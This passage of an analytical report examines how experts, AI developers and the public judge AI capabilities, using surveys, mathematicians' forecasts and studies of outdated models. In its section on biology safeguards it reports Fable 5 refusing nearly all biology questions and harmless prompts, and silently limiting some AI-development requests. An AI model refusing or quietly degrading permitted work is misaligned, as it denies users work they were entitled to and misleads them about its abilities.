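Both groups could be right, because they do different work. A first-year analyst might spend the week cleaning data and drafting summaries, while a manager with 20 years of experience might spend it negotiating with clients and settling disputes between colleagues. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Anthropic suggests these workers may have expertise that is hard for AI to copy, including tacit knowledge.

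The survey did not ask both groups about the same tasks. If it had, and they still disagreed, at least one group would be wrong. The beginners might be overlooking mistakes, as novices in the computer-based biology study did when they were completely confident in wrong answers. Or the experienced workers might never have tried giving a model a whole task.

Anthropic found that people who delegated more whole tasks to Claude thought that AI could do more of their work. Delegating may have taught them what Claude can do, but they may also have delegated more because they already thought highly of it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who have used Claude for longer are more likely to get successful responses. This is experience with a tool rather than in a profession, and a senior scientist may have very little of it.

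The people in the survey do not represent workers in general. About 30% had jobs in computing or mathematics, 23% were managers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions, so the survey leaves out experienced workers who have given up on AI or never tried it. Including them might widen the gap between experienced and new workers.

A fair test would be to take tasks from one profession, ask beginners and veterans to predict whether a model could do each of them, and have other experts grade the model's work without knowing who or what produced it.

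### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have recently had many chances to learn whether they underestimated AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025).

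In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by an internal model. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and other posts on his blog that the model solved roughly one in ten of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI tried it on, with about three hours of computing per problem. One result proved a conjecture that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009.

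Aaronson took comfort from the lack of a proof that P does not equal NP. Whether they are equal is the most famous open problem in computer science. If they are, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A Sudoku, for instance, takes seconds to check but may take much longer to solve. Most experts believe that P and NP are different.

Seven weeks later Aaronson had changed his mind. OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved that VP does not equal VNP, a version of the P versus NP problem that concerns computing polynomials. In a blog post about these and other results, he wrote that for the first time he thought a solution to P versus NP might be near, according to the Romanian news report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*.

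Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, has not changed his prediction. In June he wrote in the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He repeated this on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Events have undercut two of the arguments Fortnow made in June. AI had just resolved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Fortnow saw a "huge chasm" between that problem and the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove one of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and to solve another, on the equations of fluid flow. Fortnow had also complained that he could not get AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about complexity. Lean is a language in which a computer can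 check every step of a proof. Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP came with a Lean version.

But his main argument still stands. To prove that P and NP are different, someone must show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including ones nobody has imagined, and Fortnow sees no promising way to do that. The VP and VNP result covers only computations built from addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. Fortnow points out that a computer that can make random choices can quickly test whether one of these algebraic computations always gives zero, but the same test for simple logical circuits is one of the hard problems at the centre of P versus NP.

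Fortnow underestimated how far AI would get in five months. This doesn't refute his prediction, but it should lower confidence in his sense of how much harder some problems are than others. A single proof would refute the prediction, though confirming it could take decades. Aaronson's view is harder to assess because he gave neither a date nor a probability.

Easier problems can test these views sooner. In June Fortnow named some that he thought should be far simpler than P versus NP but still out of reach. One is to prove that no algorithm can solve satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle, in time that grows only with the square of the puzzle's size. If AI solves one or two of these problems soon, that would favour Aaronson's view, while repeated failure would favour Fortnow's.

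William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, made a different kind of mistake. In October OpenAI found a way to multiply large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that someone would soon find a faster method, or that a long period without one would gradually persuade him that none existed. Within about a month, OpenAI proved that no method using only basic arithmetic is faster. Gasarch admits he had never considered that such a proof was possible. Being asked in a survey how likely it was would have made him consider it, so experts' answers to good questions may be better than their everyday expectations.

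### What AI specialists expected

People who build and study AI have also been surprised. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote after one of the November results that he had never thought he would see such a thing in his lifetime, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). He was surprised even though he had better access to OpenAI's models than almost any outsider.

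A remark made after the event does not show what Bubeck would have predicted beforehand. Dated forecasts that people make about their own tasks are easier to check. The Epoch AI researcher who rejected Claude's article gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to write a publishable one by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. The same researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to copy an article to Substack and Epoch's website by the end of 2026, even if it worked very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the researcher is well calibrated, but if a few hundred biologists made similar forecasts about their own work each year, researchers could see within a year or two whether the profession expects too much or too little of AI.

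## What the public and AI developers believe

Surveys usually find that AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public is. This "expert–public gap" does not by itself show that the public misunderstands the technology, although reports of it often imply this. Someone can dislike AI while knowing exactly what it can do, or expect great things from it while knowing very little. To find out whether the public misunderstands AI, researchers have to ask people what they think it can do separately from whether they approve of it.

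### What Pew's surveys measured

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew's surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with only 23% of the public. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* quotes the same two figures two years after the surveys, taking them from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data about AI.

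The question measures how optimistic people are about AI, not how well they understand what it can do. An accountant who believes that AI will be able to do almost all of an accountant's work within five years, and expects to lose her job, would probably tell a pollster that AI's effect on jobs will be negative. An accountant who thinks AI will never do more than fill in forms, and looks forward to having less paperwork, would probably say the effect will be positive. The accountant who expects more of AI would therefore give the answer that is more typical of the public.

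Some of the other questions produced much smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
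| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The questions about job losses come closest to measuring what people think AI will be able to do. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses overall, and among musicians, teachers and doctors, but much less likely to expect them among truck drivers. If these answers reflect beliefs about capability at all, the public expected more of AI than the experts did in some occupations and less in others. The forecasts run to 2044, so it is too early to tell who was right.

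The word "expert" also covers a wide range of people. McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, and asked them to confirm that they lived in the US and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so an expert could be an engineer who trains models or a scholar who studies how AI affects ethnic minorities. This makes the results weak evidence about what people at frontier AI companies think.

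The experts also disagreed with one another. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the US, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers to correct for such imbalances, because no reliable figures exist on who works in AI. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

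A different group of experts, surveyed by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, gave gloomier answers. Of these technology experts, 70% expected AI to worsen wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public. The experts were also more pessimistic about privacy and elections, though less so about employment. Whether experts are more positive than the public depends on which experts pollsters choose and which subject they ask about.

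### Similar views of the present, different views of the future

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees on eight tasks, ranging from writing a routine email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It asked when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use AI for it.

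The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, especially on the complex tasks, but disagreed sharply about the next few years. About a quarter of each group thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report on the survey.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
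|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out and publish a study now | About 25% | About 25% |
| It will be able to by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

The public and AI developers could agree about what AI can do now without understanding it equally well. A member of the public might say yes because of a headline, while an Anthropic engineer might say yes after watching a model do most of a study. Both groups could also be wrong. "A scientific study" might mean an analysis of public data, which a model can do on a computer, or months of work with living cells, which it cannot do without people or robots, so a biologist and an economist could give opposite answers and both be right about their own fields.

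Even so, the result is evidence against the view that developers know what AI can do and the public does not. Most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff for any task.

The public also took AI seriously. Anthropic fed each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the US economic growth they implied for 2030. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4%, more than twice the recent rate. The median employee's answers implied 17.1%, enough to double the economy in about four and a half years. Few respondents would have named such figures themselves. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the typical American's answers as close to a scenario of "substantial change", in which the economy is 10% larger by 2030 than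 it would be without AI.

The public's percentages exclude people who answered "don't know", according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. Between 12% and 21% of the public gave that answer on each question. Counting them would reduce the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

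Expectations may be rising. When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). Chance alone is unlikely to produce a five-point change in samples this large, but two surveys a month apart are not enough to establish a trend.

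### Does experience with AI explain the difference?

Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have had different experiences of AI. If they are right, heavy AI users outside Anthropic should have expectations closer to those of its staff.

Americans who used AI regularly at work expected more of it than those who had never tried it, but much less than Anthropic staff did. The share who expected AI to be capable of at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030 was 28% among Americans who had never tried AI tools, 56% among regular users at work, and 96% among Anthropic staff.

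On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030. People in computing, engineering and science expected 33%, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Anthropic staff expected 75%. A technical job and regular use of AI together account for only about a quarter of the difference between the average worker and the average Anthropic employee.

Even that quarter may not be due to experience. People who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to try it, so their expectations could have led them to use it. The same problem affects the survey of Claude users that Anthropic published in June.

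Regular use of AI outside Anthropic may be a poor substitute for working there. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic's staff have bigger budgets for AI and often try models before their release. A regular user elsewhere might ask a free or outdated model for help with emails. Anthropic's employees have also watched from the inside as one model replaced another, which could affect their sense of how fast AI is improving more than their view of what it can do now.

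TecnoAndroid objects that if better access to models explained the gap, it should also have affected the answers about the present. This is a good objection to the idea that staff know about more powerful models, but it is less persuasive against the idea that they have seen faster progress. Two people can agree on what models can do now but disagree about how fast they are improving if only one of them has been following their recent progress.

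The groups also differed in how much time they thought AI already saved them. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 59% of the staff said the work took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who used AI at work. In the survey's appendix, this difference contributes more than any other to the gap in implied economic growth. But such impressions can be wrong, as they were for the programmers in METR's first trial. Anthropic's staff use much better tools than those programmers had and may well save a lot of time, but their estimates are weak evidence of how much.

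Another possibility is that Anthropic attracts people who already expect rapid progress. Someone who thinks AI will soon stall has less reason to join a company preparing for rapid progress, and new employees then work among colleagues who expect AI to transform the world. Anthropic could separate these explanations by surveying recruits in their first week, before they have used its internal models, and again a year later. If recruits gave the same answers as existing employees in the first survey, experience inside the company could not be the main cause.

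### Anthropic's interest in the answer

Anthropic designed the survey, polled its own staff and published the results. It sells AI models, and its value depends heavily on how good investors and customers expect future models to be. Its employees may also own shares. The company and its staff therefore have a reason to favour high forecasts, whether or not they are sincere.

Some of the staff's answers would not help promote AI, though. Most of the staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, according to IT之家, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. The rate at the time was 4.2%. In Pew's surveys, the public was more worried than the experts, with 56% highly concerned about job losses compared with 25% of the experts. The two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the answers show that people close to AI can be either less or more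 worried than the public about its effect on employment.

In Anthropic's samples of employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to reason about AI and jobs in much the same way, but start from different beliefs about how capable AI will be.

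The staff sample included every department, but Anthropic did not weight it, and one company's employees cannot represent AI developers in general. Staff at Google or Meta might have given lower numbers. A far larger share of Americans than of Anthropic staff also do manual or service work that a language model cannot do. An Anthropic lawyer who expects AI to do 75% of her work and a roofer who expects it to do 5% of his may therefore agree about what AI can do.

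Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the survey's authors, says the company published the results because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere. This is plausible for software companies but much less so for a hospital, which cannot reorganise itself around a new model every few months. Adopting AI early is also little evidence that forecasts for 2030 are right.

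Some of the forecasts can be checked before 2030. About 90% of the staff expected AI to be able to carry out and publish a study by 2027. By the end of that year, it will be clear whether nearly all of the staff were too optimistic or most of the public was too pessimistic.

### Rating AI highly without wanting it

The Anthropic Public Record, a survey Anthropic (2026) published in June, comes closer to separating beliefs about AI's capability from approval of its use, because the same people answered questions about both. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The survey listed 14 workplace tasks and asked how well AI could do each one today and how much AI involvement people wanted in that task in their own job.

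Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work for research and data analysis, the tasks at which they rated AI most capable. For most of the 14 tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement.

If 75% of the sample think AI is at least as good as people at research and nearly half do not want it in their own research, at least a fifth must hold both views, because the two groups add up to more than 100%. Better information about AI's abilities might not change these people's minds about using it, since they already rate it highly. They may enjoy doing the work themselves, worry about losing the skill, or fear that their employer will need fewer people.

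Most people probably take "research" at work to mean looking things up and comparing sources, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how well the public understands AI in science. When Anthropic asked nine months later about carrying out and publishing a scientific study, only about a quarter of respondents thought AI could do it. A pollster would have to describe the biological task to find out what the public thinks of AI in biology.

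People were still more willing to accept AI on the tasks they thought it did well. Seeing AI do a task well may make people more willing to use it. People may also rate AI poorly on tasks they want to keep for humans, such as looking after customers.

Almost half of the respondents (48%) put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. Job losses were the most common fear, at 64%. Respondents were more likely to worry about criminals and terrorists using AI than about AI "going rogue".

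Seventy-one percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Inexperience with AI does not fully explain this. Among the 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% wanted government involvement, even though these heavy users were less worried about every harm on the list and trusted AI companies more than other people did.

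### How experts and the public weigh risks and benefits

People may also disagree about AI because they give different weight to its risks. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues tested this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a peer-reviewed version of which appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant read 15 statements about the next ten years, drawn at random from 71, some hopeful ("AI promotes innovation") and some alarming ("AI considers humans as a threat"). Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

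The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Risk | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Benefit | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Overall value | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but even they rated the 71 developments slightly negatively overall. The two groups agreed fairly well on which developments were more likely (a correlation of 0.73). The public thought AI was more likely than the experts did to destroy humanity or escape human control, and less likely to improve people's health.

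Brauner and colleagues then calculated how people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall rating. The equations are approximately:

- Experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

When judging AI, experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk (0.62 against 0.20), while the public gave it about twice as much. The same increase in risk therefore lowered the public's opinion of AI more than it lowered the experts'.

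This difference in weights explains almost none of the gap in the average ratings. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives an overall value of −0.20, the same as the public's actual average, so the public would have disliked AI just as much if it had weighed risks and benefits as the experts did. The groups differed mainly because they saw different amounts of risk and benefit in the same developments.

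The equations cannot prove that people reach their opinions this way. Whether something is useful and whether it is good are nearly the same question, and someone who dislikes AI may rate it as risky for that reason. The samples also differ in ways unrelated to expertise. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were men, compared with about half of the public, and the experts were typically about 15 years younger. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and through published email addresses, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that the survey dates from early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what either group thinks of today's models.

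### Does the public just need more facts?

Brauner and colleagues found that the public and experts disagreed about how risky and useful AI would be. But participants rated the risk to themselves, so their answers could differ without anyone being misinformed. A truck driver, for example, has more to lose from self-driving vehicles than a professor of computer science. The disagreement is therefore not clear evidence for the "deficit model", the view that people distrust a technology because they lack facts about it and would agree with the experts if someone explained it properly.

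Scholars of science and society have criticised the deficit model for decades. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in the north of England whose land received fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists first told the farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last a few weeks, partly because they had misjudged how the fallout would behave in upland soil. On some farms the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers knew a lot about their land and sheep that the scientists had not asked about, so their distrust was not a sign of ignorance.

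Two studies of other technologies, both cited by Brauner and colleagues, suggest that values shape people's views as well as knowledge does. Siegrist and others (2007) compared 375 members of the public with 46 experts on nanotechnology and found that differences in knowledge did not fully explain why the groups saw different risks. Sjöberg (1998) found that attitudes and moral values shaped people's views of nuclear waste more than technical understanding did.

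Some studies have found that people with more technical skill trust AI more, but Lee and others (2024), also cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier. The Public Record contains both patterns. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job losses than those with no education beyond high school, while people who used AI every day at work were less likely to worry than those who did not use it at all (54% against 70%). Daily users may have learned that AI is less threatening than it seems, or people who feel threatened by AI may avoid it.

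Knowing more about frontier models does not always make people more comfortable with them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. These developers worry partly because they think AI is so capable.

Public attitudes have also changed little while AI has improved a great deal. In 2024, 51% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 11% said they were more excited. By June 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%, according to Tech Trenches. The Public Record suggests that many people who rate AI highly still do not want it in their work. A defender of the deficit model could argue that most people have not noticed the improvement, which might also be true.

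The deficit model is better at explaining what people believe about capability. For each of Anthropic's eight tasks, up to 40% of Americans think AI will never be able to do it, and evidence can show that such a claim is wrong. For example, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could never make a Nobel-level discovery, although people designed AlphaFold and chose the problem it solved. Someone could accept this and still not want AI used in their own laboratory.

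People also have to trust whoever supplies the facts. Only 15% of respondents to the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. People who distrust a company's decisions may still believe its test results, but they have some reason to doubt them, particularly when the company profits from impressive scores. Results from independent testers would probably do more to correct the public's mistakes about capability than the same results from a developer.

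## Why people misjudge what models can do

AI has surprised virologists, superforecasters, mathematicians and its own developers, so the habits of a single profession cannot explain the errors. The evidence for the many proposed causes is uneven, and even a well-documented problem may have little effect on what people believe. For example, researchers have measured how old the models in medical studies are, but not whether doctors who read those studies think less of AI as a result.

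| Possible cause | Usual error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Using old or free models | Too low | Mostly conjecture |
| Safeguards that block biology | Too low | Good evidence of refusals, none on beliefs |
| Studies of outdated models | Too low | Good evidence of delay, none on beliefs |
| Judging from a few answers | Either | Experiments, mostly with old models |
| Long, confident answers | Too high | Experiments, with old models |
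| Knowing only one of the two fields | Either | Some evidence for biologists, little for AI specialists |
| Incentives | Either | Mostly conjecture |

### Old and free models

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different models for different work. Many tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and have not changed their minds since. Others pay up to $200 a month for coding agents, use them professionally, and watch them finish work that would normally take days or weeks.

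Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's main example, in which ChatGPT's voice mode gets very simple questions wrong while the best coding agent OpenAI sells can spend an hour reorganising an entire code base. Willison adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Many people would expect the version they can speak with to be the smartest.

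Karpathy thinks even people who pay for the best model can misjudge what AI can do, because progress has been much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works well when software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests, but essays and advice are much harder to score automatically. Companies also concentrate on programming because business customers pay well for it. Someone who uses the best model to write emails may therefore notice little improvement from year to year.

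If Karpathy is right, biologists who mostly write code should see much faster AI progress than those who mostly grow cells, so their impressions of AI should differ. Software can check an analysis script in seconds, but a cell culture takes days or weeks to produce a result, so developers cannot easily train a model on millions of cultures. Karpathy did not discuss biology, but his argument fits the results of ABC-Bench, where models outperformed biologists most consistently on coding.

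The same unevenness could also lead people to overestimate what models can do. A programmer who watches an agent rebuild an application in an afternoon may assume it would be equally good at planning a clinical trial.

Karpathy offered no data, and the survey of Anthropic's staff and the US public counts against the argument, because the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today despite using very different tools. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of a group of biologists some training and a month with the best available agent. If they then predicted models' scores on unfamiliar tasks no better than the other half did, lack of access would not explain their errors.

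Even the most expensive subscription does not include unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations in April 2026, but the public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. During those two months, an outsider could have tested every public model, wrongly concluded that AI could not do some task, and had no way of finding out. A lag of a few months cannot explain larger errors, such as the forecasts that missed the VCT result by more than five years.

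### Safeguards in biology

Biologists have an additional problem, because a public model may not answer their questions even when it could. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests on certain subjects. If a classifier detects a request about biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safeguards broad so it could release the model sooner, and that users see a notice whenever the switch happens.

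Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists are a small share of users, so the rate for them could be much higher. If 30 sessions in every 1,000 concerned biology and all 30 went to the weaker model, the overall rate would be 3%.

Outside tests suggest that biologists constantly ran into the safeguards. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found that Opus answered in Fable's place on about 8% of a general set of tasks, and most of those answers were to science questions.

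The safeguards also make published scores harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores using the same method and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods measure the product customers get, and in biology both could make the underlying model look weaker than it is.

In August Anthropic narrowed the classifiers, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The change mainly helped healthcare professionals and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. The company's help page advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

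Biologists can apply for more access than the public gets. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The newer Mythos 5.2 is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI has a similar system for its life-sciences model, which eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

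A virologist with an ordinary Fable subscription therefore sees less than the model can do, though it is harder to say how much less. In blind comparisons that Anthropic described at the launch, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A biologist whose questions go to Opus would miss that improvement. But the judges worked for Anthropic, and a preference does not show how much better the chosen hypothesis was.

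Safeguards do not explain older mistakes well. The VCT forecasts, for example, were made more than a year before Fable 5's release, and Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. Even now, the model that answers in Fable's place is about a year newer than o3, which beat most virologists on the VCT, so it is probably good enough to surprise a biologist who thinks AI is useless for troubleshooting.

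Limits on a model should also mislead users less when users can see them. Fable 5 at first limited some requests about developing AI models without telling the user, so a researcher who got a poor answer had no reason to blame anything but the model's ability. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised, and said it would make this limit visible.

How safeguards affect biologists' opinions of AI is still conjecture. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that customers complained soon after the launch that Fable 5 refused harmless questions, and that Anthropic did not immediately respond when a reporter asked how often this happened. But customer complaints don't show what biologists in general think, and no developer seems to have published a refusal rate for professional researchers. If biologists with access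 to Mythos judged AI no more accurately than similar biologists without it, safeguards would not be a significant cause of error.

### Studies of outdated models

Scientists also learn about AI from research papers, which often describe models that developers have since replaced. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, for example, covers models from late 2023 and lists the delay before publication as a limitation.

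*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay across medicine. The study collected 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 that named a suitable model in the title or abstract, it calculated the time between the newest named model's release and the publication date. The average delay rose from about 4 months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

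Some increase in the delay was inevitable, because a model gets a month older every month once its developer stops updating it. If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average delay would have reached almost 33 months. They switched to newer models, but only a little more than half as fast as needed to keep the delay constant.

The true delay may be shorter than these figures. The researchers treated GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as a single family, and the 2,070 publications that named either one had a median delay of two years. But ChatGPT has run on many models, so a 2025 abstract that mentions only "ChatGPT" may describe a test of a much newer model than GPT-3.5.

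Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence in medicine, were especially far behind, with the median trial testing a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Of the trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than preprints.

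Comparing only model families still in development weakens this argument, because it excludes many of the trials that delay affected most, and only 22 trials remain. Suppose two teams both choose the newest model in 2023. One posts a preprint three months later, and the other runs a trial that takes two years. By the time the trial appears, the developer may have discontinued the model. The trial would then count as a study of a discontinued family and be excluded, even though both teams made the same choice.

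Gringras and Salahshoor instead measured how far researchers' models were behind the best one available at the time of the test. Across 12,668 papers in several fields, the median gap was 10.45 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did state them, the median gap was 3.52 points. The difference may arise because researchers who report dates also choose better models, or because the estimated dates are often too late.

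Studies of old models usually make AI look weaker than it is, but as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, an old result can still be correct. Repeating a random sample of old studies with current models would show how often the conclusions change. Publication delay matters little if biologists and doctors form their opinions of AI mainly from using it and from the news.

### Judging a model from a few answers

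Nobody can try a model on every task, so people ask a few questions and guess how it would do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Each participant estimated the probability that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

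For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it could answer the other. When their estimates did change, a computer could predict the changes fairly well. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry made people doubt that the model could answer a question about metabolism. Wrong answers tended to change people's minds more often than right ones.

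Inferring one ability from another works when judging people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can calculate how a household's spending responds to its income can almost certainly do basic arithmetic. Llama-2, a model from 2023, answered a spending question of this kind correctly and then got a simple sum wrong. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that it would get the sum right.

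Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the real performance of eight models. For each question, they calculated:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the probability a person gives to the model being right, and y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much it matters to doubt the wrong answers. If α is 1, the model is worth using whenever b is above 50%, but if α is 99, as it might be for medical advice, b has to be above 99%. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

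| Model | Score when a 50% chance of success is enough | Score when 99% is needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models. It scored best when mistakes did little harm but worst when they did a lot. Its correct answers made people too confident in it on questions it got wrong.

The evidence that better models can mislead people more is weak. At the 99% level, the best and worst of the eight models differ by only 0.013. The expectations in this comparison came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. The people surveyed also did not know which model they were judging, so they had no reason to expect more from a strong one. The study provides much stronger evidence that people generalise in predictable ways and that their generalisations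 are sometimes wrong.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) attributes the pattern to people judging AI by what humans find difficult. People take failure at a task that is easy for humans as a sign that AI is bad in general, and success at a task that is hard for humans as a sign that it is good in general. The paper's laboratory experiments supported this. A biologist who sees a model miscount the letters in a word may therefore wrongly dismiss it for data analysis, while one who reads that AI has proved a famous theorem may expect too much of it in the lab.

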